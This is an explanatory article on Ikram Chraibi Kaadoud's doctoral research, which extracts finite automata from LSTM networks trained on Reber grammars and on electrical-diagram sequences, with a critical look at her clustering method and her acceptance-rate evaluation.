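# Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud's doctoral research on extracting sequence rules from recurrent neural networks

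## What was the thesis trying to explain, and why did it start from human learning?

Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud is a computer scientist who works on interpretability, the study of how trained machine-learning systems work internally. For her doctorate, she asked whether a person can extract the rules a neural network has learned from sequences of symbols and draw them as a diagram. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples until the outputs are right. Any regularities in the examples end up spread across the weights, in a form that an engineer can't read directly.

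Chraibi Kaadoud defended her thesis, *Apprentissage de séquences et extraction de règles de réseaux récurrents*, at the University of Bordeaux on 2 March 2018. The title means "Sequence learning and rule extraction from recurrent networks", and the subtitle gives the application, drawing technical diagrams. She worked with Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and Algo'Tech, a company in Bidart that makes software for drawing electrical diagrams. Algo'Tech paid for the thesis, as Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre (2021) acknowledge in *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences*, the journal article that came out of it. Her co-authors, Nicolas Rougier and Frédéric Alexandre, belong to both Inria and an institute for neurodegenerative diseases in Bordeaux, which partly explains why a project on wiring diagrams begins with human memory.

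### Rules that experts cannot state

The electrical diagram of an industrial installation can run to more than a hundred pages. National and international norms cover most of the electrical trade, and the basic symbols are much the same everywhere. But Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre pointed out in *Implicit knowledge extraction and structuration from electrical diagrams* (2017) that no norm governs how to design and organise the diagram. Each company relies on its own experience and know-how, and the final PDF booklet shows the components without the reasoning behind their arrangement. That paper applied graph analysis, text analysis and clustering to the problem. In the thesis, Chraibi Kaadoud concentrated on order. Listing the components along each wire turns the diagram into a set of sequences, only some of which an expert would draw.

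Experts are hard to learn rules from because, according to the abstract of Chraibi Kaadoud's thesis, they lose touch with the rules they follow. A beginner follows the rules of the trade deliberately, but after enough repetition the choice comes automatically and the rule no longer comes to mind. Working implicitly is faster, more robust and less tiring than reasoning explicitly, but an expert who relies on it is less flexible and has trouble explaining the work to a successor.

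In psychology, implicit learning means picking up regularities through exposure or practice without being able to state them. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues contrast ranking students by their marks, which a person can explain, with typing a long series of symbols that contains hidden repeated passages. The typist gets quicker at reaching the keys but may never notice the repetition. They consider most professional expertise closer to the typing example. If a neural network can learn the same regularities from examples that experts have produced, the knowledge is then in a system whose internal activity a researcher can record in full.

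### A small grammar to practise on

The electrical diagrams had no written grammar against which to check extracted rules, so Chraibi Kaadoud first tried the approach on artificial sequences whose rules she knew. A grammar here is a set of rules that determines which sequences of symbols are valid. A simple one can be drawn as an automaton, a graph of states joined by labelled transitions. Nicolas (1996), in the psychology review *L'apprentissage implicite*, compares it to a road map in which the states are towns and the transitions are one-way roads, each marked with a letter. The letters along any route from the first town to the last, read in order, form a valid string.

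The Reber grammar, named after the American psychologist Arthur Reber, uses seven symbols (B, T, P, S, X, V and E). It has six nodes, numbered 1 to 6 here, and twelve transitions. B, for "begin", leads into node 1. From node 1, T leads to node 2 and P to node 3. From node 2, S loops back to node 2 and X leads to node 4. From node 3, T loops back to node 3 and V leads to node 5. From node 4, X leads to node 3 and S to node 6. From node 5, P leads to node 4 and V to node 6. The only transition out of node 6 is E, for "end".

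The string BTXSE is valid. B leads to node 1, T to node 2, X to node 4 and S to node 6, where E ends the string. A string with a long run of S after the T is also valid, because node 2 has a loop. BPSE fails at its third symbol, since P leads to node 3 and only T or V can follow from there. T, P, S, X and V each label two different transitions, so the last symbol alone does not always determine what may come next. For example, BT and BPT both end in T, but BT can be followed by S or X, and BPT by T or V.

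### Reber's experiment of 1967

Reber's work grew out of a project called Grammarama, which George Miller and Noam Chomsky began at Stanford in the summer of 1957. Miller gave people strings from an artificial grammar and asked them to discover the rules, assuming they would do so by testing hypotheses. Reber, then a student at Brown University, doubted that children learn a language that way. He built more complex grammars and hid the purpose of the exercise by presenting it as a simple memory experiment.

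Nicolas describes the two experiments that Reber published in 1967. In the first phase of each, participants memorised strings of consonants that a grammar had generated, without any hint that rules existed. In the second phase they met new strings. The first experiment tested how easily they could learn these, and they did better when the new strings came from the same grammar as the old. In the second experiment Reber told them that the strings had followed rules and asked them to judge 44 new ones, half of them grammatical. They judged 79% correctly, or about 35 of the 44, where guessing would have given 50%. They could not say what the rules were. (The diagram that Nicolas prints for this study carries other letters than the seven-symbol version, and VXVS is one of its valid strings, but it works in the same way, with forks, loops and one-way arrows.)

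A fifth of the judgments were still wrong, so nobody had mastered the grammar. People also had little access to what they did know. Allen and Reber retested participants from a later study of the same kind after two years, with no fresh practice. The participants could still tell grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, although nine in ten believed they were guessing.

### Abstract rules or remembered fragments?

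Psychologists have argued ever since about what such participants learn. Reber held that they acquire an abstract, unconscious representation of the structure. His best evidence came from changing the letters. In a 1969 experiment that Nicolas reviews, people memorised 18 strings, three at a time, until they made no errors, and then moved on to a new set. People whose new strings kept the grammar but used different letters learnt them as well as people whose letters had stayed the same. When Reber kept the letters and changed the grammar, errors rose. If people had been relying on memory for particular letter combinations, they should have done better with the old letters and a new grammar than with new letters and the old grammar, but they did worse.

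Reber and Lewis added a statistical argument in 1977. They had participants rearrange scrambled letters into valid strings and counted the adjacent letter pairs in the answers. The pair frequencies correlated at 0.72 with those in the full set of strings the grammar can generate, but at only 0.04 with those in the strings the participants had studied. People who merely reproduced the frequencies in their study list would not produce that pattern.

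Dulany, Carlson and Dewey challenged the claim in 1984 by testing what participants were aware of. They asked participants to underline the part of each string that made it look grammatical, or to cross out the part that made it look ungrammatical. The marks amounted to partial, imperfect rules about small groups of letters, and these rules were enough to account for all of the participants' performance. Reber and his colleagues replied that marking letters is more like recognition than recall, and does not show that participants used those letters to make their judgments. Nicolas favors the memory account overall, but grants that whether they used the marked letters is still an open question. Later work also qualified the letter-swapping result by showing that people still beat chance with new letters, but usually by less.

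The psychologist Pierre Perruchet has argued most strongly for the memory explanation. In *Discordes autour de l'acquisition du langage* (2006), he describes an experiment in which Ken Richardson and colleagues showed students drawings of robots with certain features that inconspicuously varied together. When shown a second batch, the students "recognised" robots that followed the same correlations, although all the robots in that batch were new. They seemed to have unconsciously abstracted a rule. Perruchet and two colleagues then asked students to choose between a robot that followed the correlation but resembled none of the originals and one that broke it but looked like a robot they had seen. The students chose the robot that looked familiar. Perruchet reports that whenever researchers have tested the two explanations against each other in this way, the results have gone against unconscious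 rules.

That is a sweeping claim from someone who takes part in the debate, and he concedes that in most tasks it is much harder than with the robots to see how simple association could imitate a rule. But his account also covers cases where there is no rule to abstract. French speakers asked to spell the invented word "bariveau" prefer that ending to "barivot", though no rule of grammar requires it. In written French, a final "o" sound after a "v" is spelled "eau" 71% of the time and "ot" 1.4% of the time, and people's preferences follow these frequencies.

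The basic Reber grammar is a poor test for deciding between the two camps, because a perfect score on it is compatible with either theory. A learner who remembered only which pairs of symbols occur together would wrongly accept BTVVE, because BT, TV, VV and VE all appear in valid strings. A learner who remembered triples would reject it, because BTV never occurs. Any two consecutive symbols of a valid string determine the node reached, so for strings that start with B and end with E, remembering three-letter fragments separates valid from invalid strings exactly as well as the map does.

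Fragments of fixed length are no longer enough for the embedded Reber grammar, which Chraibi Kaadoud also used. This grammar places a whole Reber string inside a frame whose second symbol must recur just before the end, as T does in BTBPVVETE. The string in the middle can be arbitrarily long, so a fragment of fixed length can't always include both matching symbols.

Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues describe two competing traditions. One treats sequence learning as associating each symbol with its successor, and measures it by how fast people respond. The other treats it as acquiring a grammar. The researchers work mainly within the second because they hope to extract an automaton, and their experiments do not test it against the first.

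### How far the network resembles the learner

A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries an internal state forward, so its response to a T can depend on what came before it. In the simple version that Jeffrey Elman described in 1990, the network keeps a copy of its latest internal activity in a "context layer" and reads it with the next symbol. Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre (2019) explain, in a preprint with the same title as the 2021 article, that the context layer is small and the recent past overwrites the older past, so the network cannot hold a stable version of the rules when sequences are long and ambiguous. Long short-term memory (LSTM) adds memory cells with gates that control what each cell stores, forgets and outputs, so information can survive many steps. For the thesis, Chraibi Kaadoud built networks of both kinds, compared them on the Reber grammars,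 and extracted her automata from the LSTM.

The network was trained to predict each next symbol in a string by estimating a probability for every symbol. Given B, for example, it should predict T or P. A string of *n* symbols yields *n* − 1 such exercises. The training set for the basic grammar held 200,000 strings, all valid, which gave nearly 1.4 million exercises.

This last feature is the main ground for comparing the network with people. In the conference poster *Modeling Implicit Learning* (2019), Chraibi Kaadoud lists the lack of any notion of positive or negative examples as a characteristic of human implicit learning. A child mostly hears correct sentences, and a trainee mostly sees diagrams that work. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition have long argued that nobody can derive rules from correct examples alone. Perruchet thinks they are probably right and concludes that speakers do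 without rules. Wrong examples would only confuse a learner who relies on memory. If so, the condition that network and learner share fits his theory at least as well as Reber's. The training procedure also points toward his theory, because a network that learns to give probabilities for the next symbol is learning frequencies in context. One may be able to describe the result as an automaton, but nothing in the training requires one.

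The comparison between people and the network is looser in other respects. Reber's participants in 1969 studied 18 strings, and the network got about eleven thousand times as many. The participants had some correction, since they repeated the strings until they could reproduce them, but nobody showed them the right answer after every letter, whereas the network was corrected at each letter through its prediction error. After training on the basic grammar, the LSTM sorted valid from invalid strings with over 99% accuracy, compared with 79% for the people in the 1967 experiment, although the two tests used different strings.

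The expert in the thesis also differs from the participant in Reber's laboratory, because the expert once knew the rules and stopped thinking about them, while the participant never knew them. An LSTM trained from scratch was never given the rules either, so it models learning by exposure and does little to explain how a rule that someone once followed on purpose becomes a habit. "Implicit" also means different things for people and networks. For a person it is a claim about awareness, which psychologists probe with questions, while for a network it means only that the rules are not written anywhere in readable form.

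In the preprint, Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues say their purpose is "to model implicit learning". In the 2021 article, they name their main contribution as a method for extracting knowledge from LSTMs, which is the easier claim to defend. An automaton extracted from a network would show that a system trained only on valid strings can come to behave according to a grammar, but not that people store one. To show that, one would at least want to train a network on the few strings that Reber's participants saw and check whether it makes errors on the same test items. Algo'Tech's problem does not depend on how people store what they know. If the regularities of the draughtsmen's work are in the diagrams, a network can learn them from there.

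## How is an automaton extracted from an LSTM?

Once the LSTM is trained, Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues feed it new valid strings and record its internal activity after every symbol. They sort the recordings into groups and draw an arrow from one group to the next each time the network moves between them. The groups become the states of an automaton, and a standard algorithm then merges any interchangeable states.

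### The network

The network has only 424 adjustable weights. Its input layer has seven units, one for each symbol of the Reber grammar, and only one is on at a time. Its seven output units give the estimated probability of each possible next symbol. The hidden layer between them has four LSTM blocks, each with two memory cells that share three gates, for a total of 8 cells and 12 gates.

The network has 424 weights. The eight cells and 12 gates each receive the seven inputs and the eight cell outputs from the previous step, which takes 20 × 15 = 300 weights. The seven output units each receive the seven inputs and the eight cell outputs, which takes another 7 × 15 = 105. The remaining 19 weights are biases, one for each gate and output unit, which are constants added to whatever the unit receives.

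At each time step a gate adds up its weighted inputs and squashes the sum into a number between 0 and 1, using the logistic function f(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). A cell adds up its own weighted inputs to get a number, net(t). Two equations then give the cell's stored value s and its output y:

s(t) = g(net(t)) · in(t) + s(t − 1) · forget(t)

y(t) = h(s(t)) · out(t)

Here in(t), forget(t) and out(t) are the current values of the input, forget and output gates. The functions g and h are logistic functions rescaled so that g ranges from −2 to 2 and h from −1 to 1.

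The first equation adds new content to what the cell already holds. Suppose a cell is empty, g(net(t)) is 1.5 and the input gate is 0.9. The cell then stores 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. If the input gate drops to 0 and the forget gate stays at 1, the cell still holds 1.35 a hundred symbols later. With the forget gate at 0.5, it would hold about 0.001 after ten symbols.

The second equation determines what the rest of the network receives. Since h(1.35) is about 0.59, the cell outputs about 0.59 when the output gate is fully open and 0 when it is closed, although it stores the same value in both cases. Graves, Eck and colleagues describe a block with a closed output gate as offline.

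*Learning to Forget* (Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins, 2000) introduced the forget gate because LSTMs without it failed on continual versions of the usual test problems, where the input is one unbroken stream. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues copied this design, including the starting biases. Ignoring the small random weights, these biases give the first block a forget gate value of about 0.62 and the last one about 0.88, so some blocks keep their contents longer than others from the start. For grammars with separate strings, the program also resets all the cells to zero before each string, so the forget gates are needed less.

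During training, the program traces prediction errors back through time only along the stored values s, which limits the computation needed. According to the 2021 article and the main text of the 2019 preprint by Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues, the training data contained only valid strings, although a figure caption in the preprint mentions invalid ones.

The size of each weight adjustment starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 1% every 100 time steps. If a time step is one symbol, as it is elsewhere in the article, the adjustments halve about every 6,900 symbols, and after 100,000 they are below a ten-thousandth of their starting size. The network would then have done nearly all its learning in the first few per cent of its 1.4 million exercises.

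### Eight numbers per symbol

To extract the automaton, the researchers generate new strings from the same grammar and run them through the network. After each symbol, they save the outputs of the eight cells as a list of eight numbers, called the hidden pattern for that time step. They label each pattern with its symbol and time step, so BTXSE gives B0, T1, X2 and S3. The E has no pattern because nothing comes after it for the network to predict.

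The method's main design choice is to save only the cell outputs. An LSTM also has gates and stored values, and earlier researchers who found that extraction fails on LSTMs suspected that part of the information was in the gates. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues leave both out for two reasons. Saving one number per cell keeps the patterns small enough to cluster. A cell's output also results from everything that happens inside the unit, including the gates, so they expect it to carry enough information for an accurate automaton.

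The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a cell's output is multiplied by its output gate. When the gate is nearly shut, the output is close to zero whatever the cell has stored. In the embedded Reber grammar, for example, the network must remember the second symbol of the frame until just before the end. Suppose one cell stores 1.35 for T and −1.35 for P. This memory isn't needed while the network reads the inner string, so the output gate could sit at 0.01. The cell's output would then be 0.006 for T and −0.006 for P. If no other cell carried the difference, the two cases would almost certainly fall into the same group, and the automaton would wrongly accept BTBPVVEPE, where the frame opens with T and closes with P.

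Leaving out the gates does less harm. Their values at each step depend only on the current symbol and the previous cell outputs, so they carry no memory of their own. The network carries sixteen numbers from one step to the next, eight stored values and eight outputs, and the method uses half of them. The hidden patterns may also miss information because direct connections from input to output let the current symbol influence the prediction without passing through the hidden layer. Two identical hidden patterns can therefore come with different predictions.

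The memory of T or P could still be visible in the trained network's outputs all along, and checking this would require looking at the stored values. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues suggest that later work examine the gates and stored values to explain how LSTMs handle long dependencies. They also say their method should carry over directly to gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are simpler relatives of the LSTM. The method may be better justified there, since a GRU has no stored value separate from its output.

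### Sorting the patterns into clusters

Each hidden pattern is a point in eight-dimensional space. An automaton needs a limited number of states, so the researchers group nearby points with k-means, a common clustering algorithm. The user chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It uses only the distances, not the symbols or their order.

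To compare different values of k, the researchers use the silhouette coefficient, which Peter Rousseeuw published in 1987. For one pattern it is

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance from the pattern to the others in its own cluster, and b is the average distance to the patterns in the nearest other cluster. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the coefficient is 0.8, and the pattern sits well inside its cluster. With a and b equal it is 0, and the pattern lies on the border. With the two values swapped it is −0.8, and the pattern is probably in the wrong cluster. The researchers average the coefficient over all patterns for each k and treat the k with the highest average as the best clustering.

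A high silhouette shows that the clusters are compact and far apart, but they may not correspond to states of the grammar. Because the network is reset before each string, two strings that begin with the same symbols produce identical patterns until they diverge, so the data contain many duplicates. A cluster containing only copies of one pattern has a = 0 and therefore scores 1. Giving every distinct opening its own cluster can thus raise the average, but this amounts to memorising the strings.

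### Drawing the graph

The program then replaces each pattern, in the original order, with its cluster number. In an example from Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues, k is 4 and the five patterns h0 to h4 have the cluster numbers 0, 3, 2, 2, 0. Cluster 1 doesn't occur among them, so it doesn't appear in the graph.

The graph begins with a single start node, numbered −1. For each pattern, the program adds a node for its cluster if there isn't one yet, and an edge from the previous node to this one. If two patterns in a row belong to the same cluster, the edge is a loop. Each new edge gets a weight of 1 and a label, the identifier of the symbol the network has just read. When a transition repeats, the program adds 1 to the edge's weight and appends the new identifier to its label.

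Putting the example together with the labels from BTXSE gives the following edges.

| Pattern | Cluster | Edge | Long label | Short label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h0 | 0 | start → 0 | B0 | B |
| h1 | 3 | 0 → 3 | T1 | T |
| h2 | 2 | 3 → 2 | X2 | X |
| h3 | 2 | 2 → 2 | S3 | S |
| h4 | 0 | 2 → 0 | (none) | (none) |

The last edge has no label because BTXSE produces only four patterns. The program does not return to the start node between strings, so a fifth pattern would come from the B of the next string. Since the network resets before each string, that B produces the same pattern as the first B and lands in cluster 0 again, as h4 does. The extracted graphs contain such B edges, which run from the end of one string to the beginning of the next, but the researchers leave them out of some drawings to make them easier to read. E never labels an edge, but a double circle marks each node from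 which E can follow.

The example also shows how clustering can go wrong. X2 and S3 share cluster 2, so S becomes a loop and the graph allows any number of S's after the X, but the Reber grammar allows exactly one before the string has to end. The cluster numbers are only an illustration, but a real clustering that grouped these two patterns would produce the same false rule.

The researchers draw each automaton without labels, with long labels and with short labels. The unlabeled graph shows which clusters follow which, and where the loops and forks are, but not what moves the network from one cluster to another. Long labels add the symbols and the time steps, so someone who wants to know why the network expected E after S3 can find S3 on its edge and trace the path back to the start. Because every recorded pattern adds an identifier, long labels are practical only for short runs, such as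 the 33 patterns behind one of the article's drawings. Short labels omit the time steps and list each symbol once per edge. This version is the easiest to compare with the original grammar, but it doesn't show the order of events.

### Merging states with the same future

In this graph, the same symbol may still lead from one cluster to two different clusters, which makes the automaton non-deterministic. The researchers convert it into a deterministic one, where each state and symbol lead to exactly one next state. The usual method treats "in cluster 1 or cluster 9" as a single state, and node names such as 9_1 in the preprint suggest that they used it. Any symbol that has no edge from a given state now leads to a "trash node", numbered −2.

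The researchers then minimise the automaton, reducing it to the smallest one that accepts the same strings. They use the table-filling method, which is based on a theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode. The method lists all pairs of states in a table and marks as different each pair in which only one state is final (a state where a string can end). It then checks the unmarked pairs and marks any whose states lead, on the same symbol, to a pair already marked. It repeats this step until a full pass adds no new marks. The states in each unmarked pair are equivalent, so the method merges them.

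Nodes 2 and 4 of the Reber grammar show how this works. Neither is final, so the first round leaves the pair unmarked. But S leads from node 2 back to node 2, and from node 4 to node 6, which is final. The first round marked nodes 2 and 6 as different, so the algorithm marks 2 and 4 as different too, and they stay separate. Suppose k-means had also split node 6 into two clusters, one for strings ending in SE and one for strings ending in VE. Both are final, and the only symbol that can follow either is the B of a new string, which leads from both to the same state. The algorithm therefore never marks them as different and merges them into one state.

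Minimisation can therefore merge clusters when k-means has produced too many, but it can't separate patterns that k-means has wrongly grouped. This also requires enough data, because two clusters that represent the same node merge only if both have the same continuations in the recorded strings, and a rarely visited cluster may be missing some.

### What was new in the procedure

The overall scheme of recording hidden patterns, dividing them into a finite set of states, and building and minimising an automaton comes from work published in 1992 by Lee Giles and colleagues, which Christian Omlin and Giles developed further in 1996. They divided the hidden space into a grid by cutting each hidden unit's range into a fixed number of intervals. With eight units, even three intervals each would give 6,561 boxes, most of them probably empty, whereas k-means places its clusters where the patterns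 are. The data also differed. In an earlier paper, *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues trained their networks on both valid and invalid strings. Most later studies used the Tomita grammars, small test languages whose strings contain only 0s and 1s.

The closest predecessor is a 1998 study of English sentences. In *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues trained a simple Elman network on 106 sentences from a first-year school reader, replacing each word with its category (noun, verb and so on). The network learned from valid examples alone to predict the next category. They clustered its 642 hidden patterns with k-means and built automata with between 6 and 22 states. The best automaton predicted 60% of the categories correctly, compared with 69% for the network. An Elman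 network carries forward only its hidden activity, so their clusters were based on all of the network's memory, unlike clusters based on LSTM outputs.

Schellhammer and colleagues also handled ambiguity differently. When the same input led from one state to several others, they kept only the most frequent transition, and in some tests they also removed rare ones. For an automaton with ten states, this pruning cut the transitions from 45 to 23 and lowered accuracy by only a point or two. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues record how often each transition occurs, but their published algorithm doesn't use these counts to remove any, so even a transition that occurred only once stays in the automaton.

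In *Modeling Implicit Learning*, Chraibi Kaadoud lists three additions of her own: the start node, the labels that combine symbol and time step, and the edge weights. The start node gives every test string a fixed place to begin. The other two are only partly new, because the automaton in the 1998 study already had labelled edges and thicker arrows for frequent transitions. That study also gave the average position in the sentence of the words leading to each state. Her labels replace that average with the exact time step of every move, so a reader can follow a single string through the graph.

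## How well did the extracted automata match the rules?

An extracted automaton can be wrong because the network never learned the grammar, or because the extraction lost part of what the network had learned. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues first tested the network by itself to tell these two causes apart.

### The network's own scores

The network counts as accepting a string if it predicts every next symbol well. For both the basic and the embedded Reber grammar, the researchers tested it on ten sets of 20,000 new valid strings and ten sets of 130,000 invalid ones. On both grammars, it accepted over 99% of the valid strings and rejected over 99% of the invalid ones.

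The invalid strings were easy to reject, though. They were random arrangements of the symbols, as Chraibi Kaadoud explains in the slides of a 2022 seminar, also titled *Modeling Implicit Learning*. One of her examples, BVPXE, breaks the grammar at the second symbol, and another, BTPPPPPE, at the third. No node of the basic grammar allows more than two symbols, so most random strings must fail about as early. For the embedded grammar, the random strings averaged seven symbols, while the shortest valid string has nine. Hardly any of them can have been like BTBPVVEPE, where the only mistake is that the second symbol, T, doesn't match the second-to-last, P.

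The continuous grammar is a better test of that memory. It joins embedded strings end to end, so the network has to detect where each one begins. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues used the criterion of Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins, which requires a million consecutive symbols without a prediction error. They trained the network on 30,000 streams of 100,000 symbols each, and after each stream they froze the weights and tested it on ten more streams of the same length. The network met the criterion. A million symbols contain more than 80,000 embedded strings, so an LSTM that regularly lost the opening T or P could hardly have passed.

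The researchers extracted no automaton from this version, although in their discussion they list continuous streams among their extensions of the method. The 2021 article gives scores only for the LSTM, so it doesn't show how the LSTM compared with the Elman network that Chraibi Kaadoud tested for her thesis, *Apprentissage de séquences et extraction de règles de réseaux récurrents*.

### How many valid strings the automata accepted

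The researchers judged an automaton by its acceptance rate, the share of new valid strings it accepts. Their program begins at the start node and follows the edge for each symbol in turn. If no edge matches, it rejects the string. When only the E is left, it checks for a B edge that leads to the next string.

They built the automata from 5,000 hidden patterns at a time, with k (the number of clusters) between 6 and 500, and repeated the extraction ten times on different patterns. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues give these averages:

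| Grammar | k | Silhouette coefficient | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | above 50 | above 0.80 | 70–100% |
| Basic | above 100 | above 0.875 | 85–100% |
| Embedded | above 50 | above 0.75 | 85–100% |
| Embedded | above 100 | above 0.825 | 87–100% |

In the article's introduction, they write that the cell outputs carry enough information to extract a "fully accurate" automaton. In the results, they write that the extracted rules fit the original grammar "by 80% in the worst case", and in the discussion they put acceptance above 80% for both grammars once k exceeds 50. The abstract of the 2019 poster *Modeling Implicit Learning* also gives a figure of over 80%. But the range for the basic grammar starts at 70%, so the 80% figure holds for that grammar only if k is somewhat higher than 50. "Fully accurate" fits only the top of the ranges, where it means only that the automaton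 accepted all the valid strings it was given.

The silhouette coefficient peaked near k = 400 for both grammars. Extraction took days or weeks at that value, compared with minutes at k = 50, so the researchers suggest 50 as a practical choice. K-means takes only seconds to sort 5,000 short lists of numbers into 400 clusters, so the later steps presumably took most of the time.

Setting k to the number of nodes in the grammar, the obvious choice, gave the lowest silhouette and acceptance rate for both the basic grammar (k = 6) and the embedded one (k = 14). This is likely because a hidden pattern reflects the symbol just read as well as the position in the grammar. Node 3 of the basic grammar, for example, can be reached by P, T or X, and each probably leaves a different pattern. The basic grammar has eleven transitions, leaving out the final E, so the patterns may well form at least eleven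 natural groups. K-means with k = 6 would then have to merge some of these groups, and might merge ones that belong to different nodes.

### The missing invalid strings

The acceptance rate measures whether an automaton rejects valid strings, not whether it accepts invalid ones. With k = 1, every pattern falls into the same cluster, and the automaton is a single state that loops on every symbol. It accepts any string that begins with B, so it would score 100% even though it contains no rules.

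Accepting valid strings doesn't show that an automaton has preserved the embedded grammar's long-term dependencies. The researchers conclude that it has if it can follow a valid string to its end and find a B there. But an automaton that has merged the T frame with the P frame accepts both the valid string BTBPVVETE and the invalid string BTBPVVEPE, and the researchers didn't test the invalid one.

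They justify the one-sided test on the grounds that the network learned only from valid strings. They say this prevented them from repeating the procedure of Wang and colleagues, who had tested their extracted automata on both valid and invalid strings. But an automaton can be tested on invalid strings even if the network was trained without them. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues knew the Reber grammars and had already made invalid strings to test the network. In the caption of their overview diagram, they write that they used both kinds of string to validate the automata. The 2022 slides repeat that caption, and then list the absence of negative examples as a difference from earlier work.

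Random strings would at least have exposed an automaton that accepts nearly everything. A harder test could use valid strings with one symbol changed, particularly the second-to-last symbol in the embedded grammar. Changing that symbol would test whether the automaton encodes how the frame opened, which is the main reason for using that grammar.

### What does a large k measure?

An appendix to the article states that the program resets the network before each string, during prediction as well as training. If so, there can't be more different patterns than different openings. The strings behind the article's first drawing, BPVVE, BTXSE, BPTVVE and BTXXTTTTVVE, have 17 different openings (B, BP, BPV and so on), so at most 17 of the drawing's 33 patterns could be distinct.

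As k approaches the number of different openings, k-means can give nearly every opening its own cluster. The graph is then close to a tree of the recorded strings. Minimisation makes the tree smaller but doesn't change which strings it accepts. Such an automaton reproduces the recorded strings without capturing a general rule. For instance, the rules allow S to repeat indefinitely after BT, but the automaton would accept only as many repeats as the recorded strings contain.

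Memorising strings is enough to recognise most new valid strings from this grammar. The generating program chooses between the two ways out of each node with equal probability, so BTXSE and BPVVE, which require three choices, each make up an eighth of all strings. The 5,000 patterns for the basic grammar come from about 713 strings. The probabilities of the longer strings imply that around 88% of new valid strings would already be among those 713. For the embedded grammar, the figure is about 80%. A list of the recorded strings would therefore score around 88% on the basic grammar, which is within the range the researchers report for k above 100.

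Scores close to 100% are more informative, because the automaton must be accepting strings it was not built from. But without testing it on invalid strings, one can't tell whether it has generalised correctly.

The same reasoning suggests that something may be wrong with the lower scores. Whatever the value of k, every string used to build a graph traces a path through it, and making the automaton deterministic or minimising it should not remove that path. The score on the basic grammar should therefore never fall much below 88%. Yet the reported scores go as low as 70% for k above 50, and lower still for the smallest values of k.

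Acceptance rates rose with k, which is also odd. When two clusters merge, every existing path survives and new ones may appear. In the earlier example where X2 and S3 shared a cluster, the graph still accepted BTXSE, and it accepted BTXSSE as well. Small values of k should therefore give the most permissive automata and the highest acceptance rates, up to 100% for k = 1. The researchers take the rise as a sign that the method converges, and say that a larger k makes the automata more accurate but less general. If the automata were becoming less general, though, one would expect them to accept fewer new strings.

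The published description doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the way the program handled ambiguity may have caused it. If two edges with the same symbol leave a cluster and the program follows only one of them, it would reject some valid strings, most often when k is small and such forks are common. The acceptance rate would then partly measure how unambiguous the clusters are, not just how well the automaton agrees with the grammar.

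The program also may not have reset the network between strings during these tests. In one drawing, the researchers use k = 9 for patterns from only two strings, BPVVE and BTXSE. These have seven different openings, and k-means can't make nine non-empty clusters out of seven distinct points. Either some clusters were empty or the network carried information over from one string to the next. In the second case, equal openings would give slightly different patterns, and the comparison with a list would be only approximate. Publishing the number of distinct patterns in each run would show which explanation is right.

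### The electrical diagrams

In the industrial part of the project, the researchers wanted a graph showing how a company's draughtsmen connect components. *Implicit knowledge extraction and structuration from electrical diagrams*, the 2017 conference paper, had already presented a complete procedure for turning the raw PDF booklets into a structured view of any of a company's diagrams, which differs by company. For the sequence study, the researchers chose three diagrams of similar installations, of 30, 31 and 86 pages, with 25 different electrical components.

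Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues followed the wires through these diagrams and got several sequences, far too few to train a network. The experts told them which components were interchangeable, and the researchers used that information to generate 200,000 training sequences and 20,000 test sequences. The LSTM was over 99% accurate on the test sequences. The researchers then extracted a graph with 40 states from the first 93 time steps, using k = 41, and showed it to the experts.

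The experts found the graph meaningful and recognised in it a large part of what they knew about connecting components. The researchers conclude that a single page could summarise a diagram of several hundred pages. They call the evaluation subjective and the results preliminary, and they don't report how many experts took part or what they were asked. They are also inconsistent about whether the method can account for an expert's habits. In the results section, they say they had no opportunity to explore this, but in the discussion they say the extracted rules did contain the engineers' habits, citing the 2017 paper and the thesis.

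A larger problem is where the sequences came from. In the 2021 article, the researchers describe the electrical grammar as unknown, but the 2022 slides, *Modeling Implicit Learning*, show one with 15 nodes and 25 edges. Chraibi Kaadoud built it by hand from the three diagrams, and experts at Algo'Tech approved it. The slides also describe the domain's grammar as unknown, so the word may only mean that nobody had written one down before the project. Neither the article nor the slides state that the 200,000 training sequences came from the handmade grammar, but they probably did, since generating them automatically required some set of rules.

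If the sequences did come from the grammar, the experts' approval is weaker evidence, because people who had already approved the grammar, or their colleagues, would probably recognise their knowledge in a graph extracted from its sequences. Their reaction would still be some evidence that the graph preserved the rules in readable form. It would be little evidence that the network learned anything the experts couldn't have told the researchers, because a person had already written the rules down.

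The handmade grammar would also have allowed a stricter test than asking experts for their opinions. The researchers could have generated invalid component sequences and counted how many the automaton accepted, or checked each edge of the graph against the grammar's 25 edges, but they report neither. They could also have shown the experts a second graph with deliberate errors to see whether they noticed.

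The electrical sequences may even have been easier to learn than the Reber strings. The handmade grammar has 25 edges, and the diagrams contain 25 components. If the sequences follow that grammar, with one component on each edge and all 25 in use, then each component appears on exactly one edge. The latest component would then identify the position in the grammar, and a table of permitted pairs would predict what can follow as well as an LSTM does. In the Reber grammar, the last symbol isn't always enough to identify the position.

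## What does an extracted automaton explain about the network?

The electrical experts recognised the practices of their trade in the extracted graph, but they were judging the rules rather than the LSTM. Whether the graph also explains how the LSTM works depends partly on what counts as an explanation.

### Interpreting and explaining

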